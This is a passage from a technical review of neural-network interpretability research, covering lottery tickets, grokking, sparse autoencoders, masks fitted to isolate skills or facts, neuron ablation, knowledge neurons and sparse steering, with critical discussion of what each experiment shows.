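Nearly half of the full layer's codes were missing from the same neurons in the ticket. Many codes had moved to a different neuron, which carried the same sign pattern for the same clause. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore say that a ticket preserves a *family* of codes, meaning the clause and its pattern regardless of which neuron carries them. In their tests, retrained tickets recovered families consistently more often than codes on the same neuron.

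That comparison is weaker than it sounds. It is easier to do well on a score that ignores which neuron holds the code, and any network that solves the task needs some code for most of the clauses, so even an unrelated network would recover many families. The gap between 53% and 20% is more informative because it shows that the ticket also keeps much of the original placement.

One reason codes move is crowding. In the run described above, neuron 2 would have ended up with four 4P codes if it had kept every code it had after masking. After retraining it had three, and the fourth appeared on neuron 5.

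Four could be too many because each extra code makes a neuron's signal less reliable. Suppose a neuron carries 4P codes for two clauses with no variables in common, and responds whenever four of their eight variables are on. There are 70 ways to turn on four of the eight, and only 2 of them complete a clause, so 1 response in 35 is correct if all combinations are equally likely. With three clauses it is 1 in 165, and with four it is 1 in 455. The network can still get the answer right if other neurons carry the same clauses in different combinations, because their false alarms will occur on different inputs.

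Bebchuk and Shavit's measurements fit this account. Locations that started close to a code were more likely to lose it if the neuron had many other near-codes. Some less promising locations ended up with exact codes, apparently because training had removed competing codes from other neurons. These findings are correlational. Adding one near-code to an otherwise unchanged neuron and then training the network would test the effect of crowding directly.

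Different neurons can therefore carry the same clause, but some arrangements work better than others. A code is more likely to survive if it starts nearly right and its neuron has room for it. Wider networks allow more freedom. With 128 to 256 neurons, several quite different rules for choosing the mask all gave nearly perfect accuracy, while with 16 neurons the choice of rule visibly affected accuracy.

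Bebchuk and Shavit claim to understand tickets only in small networks that compute Boolean formulas. They compare their result to a now widely used cancer therapy when it had cured only mice. They don't expect the 4P and 3N1P patterns to appear in other designs, and even in their own networks some neurons have other patterns, such as two positive and two negative weights. They also have no reliable way to convert a good set of locations into a mask. Different conversions often gave similar accuracy but quite different numbers of exact codes.

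*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* describes a toy model with similar interchangeability. One network generates data from a few hidden patterns, and a second network, with more hidden neurons than it needs, learns from the data. Its neurons can each learn a different pattern, or several can learn the same one. In a pruning experiment with slightly correlated patterns, a ticket learned faster than the same kind of network with new random starting weights, but after enough training both reached the same solution.

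### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes all its training examples and then, much later in training, fairly suddenly starts to get new examples right too. Small networks do this on simple mathematical tasks, so researchers can compare the subnetworks that produce the answers before and after the change.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used the light-bulb task that Edelman and colleagues studied, with 3 of 40 switches connected. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples. At each stage, they removed as many neurons as they could without changing any of the network's predictions, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. While the network was memorizing, its predictions depended on a large share of the neurons. After grokking, 6 neurons were enough to produce the same predictions in three of the five runs, and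 8 were enough in the other two.

The weights of these few neurons were about as large as those of the others until shortly before the change, then grew quickly while the others' weights shrank. The other neurons also got worse at reproducing the full network's predictions, which is why Merrill and colleagues describe grokking as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one.

The numbers 6 and 8 may be a clue to what the neurons do. Three switches have eight possible settings, and a network can solve the task with one neuron for each setting. Merrill and colleagues also found a six-neuron solution. A four-neuron solution exists too, but training didn't find it. They suggest that the trained networks use some version of the six- or eight-neuron solution, but this is speculation based mainly on the number of neurons. If they are right, the knowledge is in a few whole neurons with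 specific functions, rather than in weights scattered thinly across all 1,000.

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, looked for tickets in networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers return to zero after p − 1. With p = 67, for example, 60 + 10 is 3. Their main network had 48 hidden neurons and trained on 40% of the possible pairs of numbers. They made masks by magnitude pruning at different times and applied each to the starting weights.

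Masks from before about epoch 25,000, when the network had not yet fully generalized, gave tickets that never fully generalized either. Masks taken after the network had found the general solution removed most of the delay, so the tickets got new sums right almost as soon as they had learned the training sums.

Minegishi and colleagues ran two controls to test simpler explanations for why the ticket generalizes sooner. They shrank a full network's starting weights to match the ticket's smaller total, and the network still generalized much later than the ticket. They also tried masks of the same density from random pruning and from three methods that prune before training, and these networks did worse than the full one. Which weights the ticket keeps therefore seems to matter, as well as how many.

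The mask also made the neurons readable sooner. After grokking, each neuron's weights for the numbers 0 to 66 form a regular wave. The ticket's neurons had these waves by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random. This counts against the idea that a sparse, scattered ticket must have neurons that are hard to read.

Minegishi and colleagues also froze the weights of a network that had only memorized its training examples, then used edge-popup to fit a mask. Accuracy on new sums rose to 92%. Since edge-popup also finds capable subnetworks in random weights, this doesn't show that the memorizing network already contained the general solution.

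Ordinary weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero during training, did better and reached 100%. Its strength can determine how long grokking takes. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition with p = 97. With strong weight decay they generalized after about 8,900 steps, and with a tenth as much they took about 147,000. With none, they had not generalized when that experiment ended at 50,000 steps. Yet Minegishi and colleagues report that grokked tickets generalize without any weight decay. A plausible explanation is that the mask has already removed weights that the general solution doesn't need, which weight decay would otherwise push toward zero.

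### Neurons that each carry one wave

Researchers can describe in some detail how a network's neurons combine to do modular addition. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input weight for the number x followed a wave, cos(ωx + φ). Each neuron settled on one of 11 possible values for the frequency ω. The phase φ, which sets where the wave starts, varied between neurons. Each neuron's output weight for a possible answer j followed a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase, cos(ωj + 2φ).

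The doubled phase has a purpose. He and colleagues do much of their mathematics for neurons that square their total instead of using ReLU. When such a neuron receives the numbers x and y, its contribution to the score for answer j is, apart from a constant factor,

(1 + cos ω(x − y)) · [cos ω(x + y − j) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ)]

The first term in the square brackets doesn't depend on φ and is largest when j is the right answer. The other two terms are noise. They depend on φ, so they cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spaced phases. The factor at the front can be close to zero for some pairs of numbers, where the neuron contributes little, so the network also needs neurons with other frequencies. He and colleagues found both the even spacing and the full range of frequencies in their trained network.

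They call the way a neuron acquires its frequency a lottery ticket mechanism. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequencies grow at different rates during training, and the one that starts out strongest and has input and output phases closest to the right relationship outgrows the rest. They prove this under simplifying assumptions and observe the same pattern in experiments with ReLU neurons. Only one frequency survives in each neuron, whereas a neuron in Bebchuk and Shavit's network could keep several features.

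A researcher who looked at one of these neurons would correctly identify its role, which is to carry a single frequency. But that neuron could not reliably add two numbers by itself. The answer comes from a group of neurons, about 47 per frequency on average, whose phases must balance. Random starting weights largely determine which frequency each neuron gets, but a random collection of phases and frequencies would not necessarily add numbers reliably.

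### The feature lottery

In real language models, researchers don't know the features in advance, so they have no C₀ with which to read the weights. A common way to estimate the features is to train a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that works as follows:

1. Take the list of activities z that one layer produces for a piece of text.
2. Convert it into a longer list f, in which only a few entries differ from zero.
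3. Rebuild z by giving each entry of f its own direction, scaling that direction by the entry's value and adding up the results.
4. Adjust the conversion and the directions until the rebuilt list is close to z.

In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represent dog as (1, 0), car as (0, 1) and tree as (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder could learn these as three separate directions. It would tend to represent the activity (1, 1) as a tree rather than as a dog and a car, because that takes fewer nonzero entries in f. Each entry of f is a candidate feature. Bebchuk and Shavit compare C₀ to the set of directions in such an autoencoder.

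Yang trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, to see how early in training one can predict which entries will become interpretable. The main autoencoder had 2,048 entries, with 64 active at a time, and trained for 20,000 steps. Yang took the 100 words or word fragments that activated each entry most and scored the entry by the share that had the most common part of speech. An entry with 82 nouns in its top 100 scores 0.82. Yang then measured the correlation between the ranking of the entries at various steps and their final ranking. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship.

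| Step | Share of training | Correlation with final ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

The tenth of entries that scored highest at step 1,000 had an average final score of 0.82, while the lowest tenth averaged 0.47. The average for all active entries, 0.58 in one run, is a fairer baseline than Yang's chance level of 0.22, which is the score for words picked at random. Early scores help identify good features, but with a correlation of 0.41, the ranking can still change considerably. The correlation also held among entries that respond to rarer words, so it was not just due to very common words such as "the".

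Yang's explanation is that the entries start out much alike, and this arrangement becomes unstable at a certain point early in training. Small random differences then push each entry in its own direction, and later training mostly refines the result. Yang calls this a feature lottery but says the analogy with winning tickets is weak. The winners can be identified only after some training, and Yang didn't test whether they could succeed without the other entries.

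The score records how consistent an entry is but not which part of speech it prefers, so an entry could switch from nouns to verbs without its score changing. The language model itself also didn't change during any of this. The lottery determines which autoencoder entry takes on which feature, and how the language model stores knowledge doesn't depend on that.

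## Masks fitted to isolate a fact or a skill

Lottery ticket experiments retrain the surviving weights, so they show what those weights can be trained to do. Another line of research leaves the trained weights unchanged and fits only a mask, chosen so that the network keeps or loses one skill, such as adding two numbers, or one fact, such as that a cafe is a restaurant. This tests more directly which weights a trained network needs to perform a task.

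### Fitting a mask to frozen weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, describe a method that several later studies build on:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a score l. A starting score of about 2.2 corresponds to a 90% chance of keeping the weight.
3. For each batch of examples, add random noise to every score, squash the result to a number s between 0 and 1, and keep the weight only if s is above 0.5.
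4. Run the masked network on examples of the chosen task. Compute its loss and add a penalty, α times the sum of all the scores.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent and go back to step 3.
6. At the end, keep every weight whose chance of being kept is above 50%.

The noisy gate in step 3 is

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant, here 1. With l = 2.2, U₁ = 0.1 and U₂ = 0.9, the noise term is 3.08 and s is 0.29, so the weight is off for this batch. With U₁ = U₂ the noise vanishes, s is 0.90 and the weight stays. Over many draws, the weight stays with probability σ(l).

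As in edge-popup, the program computes gradients as if s hadn't been rounded to 0 or 1. The rounding matters because mask values between 0 and 1 could rescale weights, and so change what the network computes in many more ways.

If the penalty α is too weak, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, and two tasks can seem to share more weights than they do. Too strong a penalty deletes weights the task does need. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues first fit a mask to the network's full task, raise α until accuracy starts to drop, and then lower it until the masked network has, for example, 95% of its original accuracy.

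Researchers can test a finished mask in two ways. The first keeps only the chosen weights and checks whether the network can still do the task. The second inverts the mask, removing only the chosen weights, and checks whether the network fails at the task but can still do everything else.

### A network that learned addition twice

Csordás and colleagues trained a network to take four numbers and output two sums, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Both outputs require the same operation, so an efficient network would learn addition once and use it for both. They then fitted a mask to each sum. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs for a plain layered network, where guessing scores 1%.

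| Weights in use | a + b | c + d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only the mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. To check whether the method could detect shared weights, Csordás and colleagues copied one sum's input and output weights over the other's, which forced both sums through the same hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

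In another experiment, the network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an extra input. Keeping only the weights for addition gave a network that added even when instructed to multiply. But the two skills were not separable, because removing the weights for multiplication cut accuracy to 17% on multiplication and 20% on addition. The masks overlapped most in the input and output layers, which both operations use. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two tasks share weights depends more on whether they have the same inputs and outputs than on how alike the tasks are.

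They also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They fitted a mask using nine of the ten categories, so that it would remove any weights needed only for the tenth. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing category fell by 40–60%, and accuracy on the others changed little. When aeroplanes were the missing category, the network misclassified many of them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

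Csordás and colleagues checked whether these masks are unique in small convolutional networks by fitting two masks to each of 100 combinations of a network and a pair of image categories. The two masks had an average Jaccard overlap of 93%. Two random masks would have to keep about 97% of the weights to overlap that much.

A repeatable mask can still be one of several that would work, since every search starts from the same scores and follows similar gradients. When Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from only the hidden layers of the double-addition network, leaving the first and last layers unmasked, the network still got about 90% of *both* sums right. The hidden layers apparently held spare routes for the same calculation, so the weights the mask had found were sufficient but not necessary.

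These masks select weights, and Csordás and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about neurons from them. They describe neurons as "mere 'wires'" that carry information, while the weights do the computing. A network can use the same neuron for two tasks through entirely different weights.

### Looking for the parts of a rule

A task can also have parts that nobody trained the network to do separately. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one version, three pictures show a shape that is both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth breaks the rule. A network could solve this with separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or by learning what a correct picture looks like as a whole.

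Lepori and colleagues fitted a mask for each part of the rule. They used a gate without noise, σ(βs), and raised β to 200 during the search. When the score s is 0.05, the gate is about half open (0.51) at β = 1 and almost fully open at β = 200. When s is −0.05, the gate ends up almost fully closed.

They then tested each mask on two sets of pictures, one where the odd picture was wrong only about "inside" and one where it was wrong only about "touching". If the network has separate detectors, keeping the "inside" weights should preserve accuracy on the first set only, and removing them should preserve it on the second set only.

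The first prediction held for every combination of network and rule, but the second held less consistently. In a ResNet-50 that had to check whether shapes touched and how many there were, removing the weights for touching mostly left the number skill intact, but removing the weights for number hurt both skills about equally. In BERT-Small, a small language model that had to check whether words in a sentence were singular or plural, removing weights usually had the predicted effect, and did so more reliably if the model had first been trained on ordinary text.

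Lepori and colleagues describe the touching detector in that ResNet-50 as a small, modular subnetwork, and the number detector as more diffuse. Their mask sizes don't fit this description very well. In two of the three networks they trained, the masks for touching kept 31–42% of the eligible weights, while the masks for number kept under 3%. A large set of weights can evidently be easier to remove cleanly than a small one, so mask size is a poor measure of how localized a skill is.

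Repeatability also varied within a single network. Lepori and colleagues fitted three masks for "inside" and three for "number" to the same ResNet-50. In each layer, all three "inside" masks kept 96–99% of the weights that at least one of them kept. For "number" the share was only 13–52%, so those masks don't identify a single set of weights, as the "inside" masks almost do. The "number" masks still overlap much more than chance would predict, since random masks of these sizes would share roughly 3% for "inside" and 1% for "number" if their weights were spread evenly.

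Repeating part of the analysis on ResNet-50s that had already been pruned hardly changed the pattern. Similarly, Frankle and Bau found that concept units survived a good deal of pruning.

### Can a mask create what it finds?

Supermasks give a random, untrained network abilities it didn't have, so a mask fitted to a trained network might do the same. For example, suppose a trained network always outputs its input q, and also has two routes from another input p, with strengths 3 and −3, which cancel. The network's output never depends on p, but a mask that keeps only the first route produces a network that outputs 3p, and a researcher might report finding a "p detector" in the original.

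Deleting the supposed detector, the route with strength 3, from the full network exposes the mistake. The output becomes q − 3p. The network never had the ability to output p, so the deletion only impairs its performance on its actual task.

Lepori and colleagues ran a similar control by fitting masks to networks with random weights. These masks also produced subnetworks that could do one part of the rule and not the other. For ResNet-50, these subnetworks were not significantly more or less selective than those from trained networks on any of the six parts tested. So finding that a subnetwork works on its own was almost no evidence about what the trained network did.

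Removing the weights did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In the random ResNet-50s, it cut accuracy to chance on everything. In the random BERTs, it often hurt the wrong skill. The difference between trained and random networks was significant for all four language skills, but for only three of the six visual ones. The exceptions were both parts of the inside-and-touching rule, and "number" in the network that also checked for touching. The comparison slightly favours the trained networks, because Lepori and colleagues tuned the mask settings on them and reused those settings on the random ones.

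Csordás and colleagues also tested whether masking had created a new way to do the task, by applying a fitted mask to only half of a network's layers. If it had, the masked and unmasked halves should no longer work together. In nearly all cases accuracy fell only a little. The exception was a very large double-addition network. They suspect that this network combined several routes to the answer and that the mask cut them off halfway.

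### Speech models in 2026

The objection is stronger when the masked model does *better* than the original. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, fitted masks to both the weights and the edges of HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models trained on recorded speech. An edge connects two larger parts of the model, such as an attention head and a later block of neurons. Deleting it stops the later part from receiving the earlier part's output.

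Wei and colleagues' search scores a mask higher if the weights and edges it keeps reproduce the right answers, if the rest of the network does no better than guessing, and if the mask is small. The models had no built-in way to name a vowel, so they attached a simple classifier to the end. Here are the test results for Wav2Vec 2.0 on five of their six tasks.

| Task | Trained model, no mask | Trained model, masked | Random model, masked |
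| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vowels (15 options) | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| Consonants (24 options) | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Spoken keywords | 89.8% | 94.1% | 78.1% |
| Emotions (4 options) | 59.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Faked speech | 92.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |

On these tasks, the masks for the trained model kept 1.2–3.9% of the weights and 0.6–1.6% of the edges. Wei and colleagues argue that such circuits reflect what the model learned in training, because masks fitted to random models usually did worse, often by about 10 percentage points.

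The gap shows that training left something useful in the model, but not that the unmasked model used the same circuit. On vowels, the masked model is 30 points more accurate than the original, and even a masked random model is 19 points more accurate, so fitting the mask must have added much of the ability. Fitting the mask also raised accuracy more than finetuning the model's top two layers, which reached 77.8%.

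Another experiment by Wei and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the trained classifier with a fixed random one and fitted the masks again, and accuracy on vowels was nearly the same, at 85.3%. They take this as evidence that the relevant computation is in the speech model rather than the classifier. But a random classifier assigns its outputs to vowels arbitrarily, and the speech model couldn't have encoded that assignment before the masks were fitted, so the fitting must have introduced it.

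Wei and colleagues also suggest that their approach shifts interpretation from neurons with single meanings to groups of units working in superposition. This claim is close to the inference from tickets to neurons, and the experiments don't support it any better. The masks select weights and edges, and the study doesn't test what any neuron responds to. The search also doesn't protect the model's other abilities, so it can't show which of them removing the circuit would damage. The paper averages results from three searches for most tasks but doesn't compare their masks, so it's unclear whether they found the same circuit each time.

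### Grafting finetuned weights

Setting weights to zero is a drastic change, and it is partly what gives a mask so much power. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) avoids it by *grafting*. Take a model before and after finetuning, with weights θ_pre and θ_ft. A mask γ picks a region of the model, and the grafted model has the weights

γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

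Inside the region, it uses the finetuned values, and everywhere else it uses the pretrained ones.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.6 |
| Finetuned | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.7 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grafted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.6 |

The new skill counts as localized if the region is tiny and the grafted model does the task about as well as the finetuned one. A grafting mask is fitted after finetuning that was free to change all the weights, whereas an update mask limits the changes in advance.

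A grafting mask is less able to create new behavior, since for each weight it can only choose between two values that training produced. It could still select a combination that the finetuned model never relied on, so it would be worth comparing the region with one fitted to random changes of the same size. The region also need not be unique. As with an update mask, a small region shows where the model's change can sit, but the knowledge that the change draws on may be anywhere in the network.

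### Removing chosen facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, built the removal test into the search. They wanted the smallest set of weights whose deletion would make GPT-2 forget particular facts and leave everything else alone. Their loss has four parts:

- **Suppression.** On the target facts, the remaining model should be equally unsure about every possible word.
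- **Other facts.** On facts outside the target set, its predictions should match the original model's.
- **Ordinary text.** On Wikipedia articles, its predictions should also match.
- **Size.** The deleted set should be as small as possible.

The search covered only the upper half of the model's layers. Each target set had 11 to 40 related facts, such as "a house is a building". Bayazit and colleagues measured the model's knowledge of them by its perplexity on the last word. A perplexity of 162 means the model's prediction is about as uncertain as a choice among 162 equally likely words. The table shows averages for the smallest GPT-2 over seven target sets, with three searches for each.

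| What they removed | Share of weights removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 162 | 73 | 38 |
| Weights chosen by the search | 1.4% | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24 | +15 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by the search | 4.7% | +716 | +22 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +24 | +8 | +8.3 |

Deleting the weights chosen by the search had almost exactly the intended effect. The effect also held for 20 other phrasings of the facts and in versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion weights.

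A mask's side effects depend on what the loss is designed to preserve. When Bayazit and colleagues left out the part of the loss that protects other facts, perplexity on those facts rose by about 1,700. A mask that preserves performance on two kinds of text might still damage abilities the loss didn't cover.

In one test, they removed the facts behind 363 questions in a common-sense quiz, then finetuned the model on the quiz. When they trained only the output layer, accuracy on those questions was 23%, compared with 37% for the intact model and 20% for guessing. Accuracy on the remaining test questions also fell, by an estimated 3 to 4 points based on the overall score. When they trained all the weights, accuracy on the 363 questions was 39%, compared with 43% for the intact model, so the model either relearned most of what it needed or had never entirely lost it.

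The masks rarely selected the same weights. For one set of facts, masks from different random seeds overlapped by only 3–4%, compared with about 0.6% expected by chance. The selected weights tended to be in the same parts of the network, particularly certain attention heads, which could explain some of the extra overlap. Deleting the weights from all three masks together raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single mask, but also raised it by 45 on other facts. Each search had therefore found a different way to suppress the same facts, and none had found all the weights involved.

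Bayazit and colleagues mainly compare their fitted masks with random masks of the same size, but this doesn't fully answer the objection that the search may create the structure it appears to find. A fitted mask has been adjusted thousands of times to suppress the chosen facts, and it might do this by disrupting the route from the stored fact to the answer. The researchers also split the quiz facts into two random halves and found that each half's mask hurt its own questions more than the other half's. This is good evidence that the masks are specific. But a random half of a collection isn't a natural unit of knowledge, so if a search can separate it from the other half, the boundary presumably comes from the researchers' choice rather than from how the model organizes facts.

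### Weights or neurons

Choosing whole neurons worked less well than choosing individual weights. Removing the chosen neurons suppressed the target facts at least as strongly as removing the chosen weights, but it also damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest superposition as a reason, since a neuron that helps represent the target facts may also help represent others.

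This is probably the best support from fitted masks for the view that neurons have mixed roles, but there are other possible explanations. The neuron masks removed over three times as many weights. Deleting a neuron also deletes all its connections, so the search has far fewer options, and meeting four demands would be harder even if every neuron had a fairly clear role. A neuron with a single role may also be needed for several facts. For example, a neuron for buildings would take part in facts about both houses and hotels.

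The neuron masks were also much more repeatable. Masks from different seeds overlapped by 34–44%, compared with about 2.5% for random masks of the same size. Deleting only the neurons chosen in all three searches raised perplexity by 64 on the target facts and by 3.5 on other facts, so the suppression was weak but selective. If knowledge sat in arbitrary groups of neurons, separate searches would be unlikely to choose so many of the same ones.

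*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about skills. It looks for ways to turn a large general model into a small specialized one, and finds that a skill often doesn't line up perfectly with any set of prunable parts. It therefore uses further training with an added penalty to push the wanted skill into parts that pruning can keep, while the model unlearns the skills it doesn't need. A skill found in a few removable parts after this training may not have been there before.

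The same paper finds a reason why a small network might fail to learn a narrow skill. In an artificial task where some skills build on others, a network sometimes had to train on a broad range of examples to learn one narrow skill, because learning the simpler skills prepared it for the harder one. A set of weights that can perform a skill in a trained model could therefore be unable to learn it from examples of that skill alone.

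## Removing, steering and tracing individual neurons

A direct test of whether neurons can be interpreted individually is to pick one, note what it responds to, switch it off, and see whether the network loses the corresponding ability. A well-known early test of this kind on image classifiers gave a discouraging result.

### Switching off one neuron at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored every neuron by how strongly it preferred one category of image. (Morcos later led the study that moved tickets between image datasets.) The score is

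(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activity on its favourite category and μ_rest its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

Switching off the more selective neurons did not consistently raise the loss more than switching off others. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons mattered less, though nearly all of this came from the early layers. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activities during training, made neurons less selective and networks more robust to their removal. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective neurons may mislead. They added that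 the warning might not apply to neurons selective for features such as wheels, because they had measured selectivity only for whole categories.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but measured accuracy for each category separately. (Zhou also worked on network dissection.) One neuron in an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one category out of 365 lowers the average by about 0.06 points, so a large loss in one category can be easy to miss in the overall figure.

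Many other neurons were like the bed neuron. For more than half of those in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. The damaged categories also matched what the neurons responded to, which suggests the pattern was not just luck, even though some category will always come out worst by chance. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also hurt fountains and hot springs. Removing a more selective neuron did less damage overall but more damage to its worst-affected category. Both sets of results can therefore be right, and the per-category results are more relevant to interpreting neurons.

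Categories usually depend on several neurons. Removing the five most important neurons for a category lowered its score by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random neurons had almost no effect.

Removing neurons one at a time can also miss their importance. Suppose two neurons both detect wheels and the next layer needs a signal from only one of them. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both leaves the network unable to detect wheels. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem and also points out that removing a selective neuron from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective neurons appear in the first epochs, and that removing them then does more damage than removing them later.

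### Knowledge neurons

In language models, the most ambitious claim about single neurons came from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact, and looked for them among the 36,864 neurons in BERT's feed-forward blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons that follow attention). For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the search works like this:

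1. Write several differently worded prompts that leave a blank where "Dublin" belongs.
2. For each prompt, score every neuron by how much it raises the probability of "Dublin".
3. Keep the neurons that score at least a fifth of the highest score.
4. Keep only those that pass on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjust this percentage until each fact has between two and five neurons on average.

If P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activity is w, and w̄ is its normal activity, the score in step 2 is

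w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

which the program approximates in 20 steps. The integral works out to P(w̄) − P(0), the amount of probability that would vanish if one switched the neuron off.

The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts. Switching off a fact's neurons cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being very active had almost no effect. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

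Some of this follows from the method. Step 4 fixes the number of neurons in advance, so the result doesn't show that a fact needs only about four. Since the score estimates the effect of switching a neuron off, switching off the neurons with the highest scores was bound to have some effect. The 29% cut is also relative, so it would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.43, and that answer may well still be the model's top one.

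To test when the neurons are active, Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web that mention both parts of a fact and blanked out the answer. The neurons' activity averaged 0.485 on these sentences, compared with 0.019 on sentences that mention only the first part and have a random word blanked out. Unlike the capital-city neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B, which gave nearly the same signal on every question, these neurons respond to what the sentence is about. But the two sets of sentences also differ in the kind of word that is missing. A neuron that is active whenever the name of a city fits the blank would also show such a difference, even if it didn't represent Dublin in particular.

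They also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' outgoing weights and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and never did when they edited random neurons instead. Because the edit itself supplies the new answer, its success shows that these neurons are active at the right moment, but is much weaker evidence of where the old answer was stored.

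### Facts or patterns of wording

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. BERT had to choose between singular ("this" or "that") and plural ("these" or "those") to match a noun. One neuron turned up in every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and a different one turned up in 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% with "that". Grammatical number is not a fact about the world, but it was as easy to locate in a few neurons as the facts were.

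Suppressing the plural neuron made other plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had used only four words. It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered rioting" is grammatical, but "scattered" mostly comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The effect of suppression was usually too weak to change the model's final answer, overturning at most 5.2% of its choices.

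Niu and colleagues then examined ROME, a method that edits the weights of one middle layer and is much better at changing an answer. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that these weights hold "token expression patterns", which are tendencies for certain words to follow others, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

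The evidence against the editing methods is good, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. A model might store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada. An edit that changed only one of them would fail the reversal test even if it had found exactly where that link was stored. Whether a one-way link counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition of knowledge.

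The grammar result is also encouraging for interpreting individual neurons, because a neuron that tracks plural wording across many words is readable, whatever we call its contents.

### Steering with a few dozen neurons

Steering means changing some of a model's activities while it runs, in order to change what it does. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, asked how few neurons this takes. They used three models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 tasks. Six were extractive, where the answer is already in the prompt (pick the fruit from a list), and six were abstractive, where it is not (name a country's capital). Given a bare question with no instructions, the models mostly fail, because they can't tell which task is meant. Ten worked examples in the prompt usually fix this. The method tries to replace the examples with a small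 push to a few neurons:

1. Measure each neuron's average activity on prompts with ten examples and on prompts with none. Call the difference a′.
2. On the prompts with no examples, estimate how much the score of the right answer would rise per unit of extra activity in each neuron.
3. Multiply the two, and start with the n neurons that have the largest expected effect.
4. Adjust how hard to push each neuron, dropping some and bringing in others but never using more than n. Re-estimate the effects after every change, for up to 50 rounds.
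5. On new prompts, add s · a′ to each chosen neuron, where s is the strength found in step 4.

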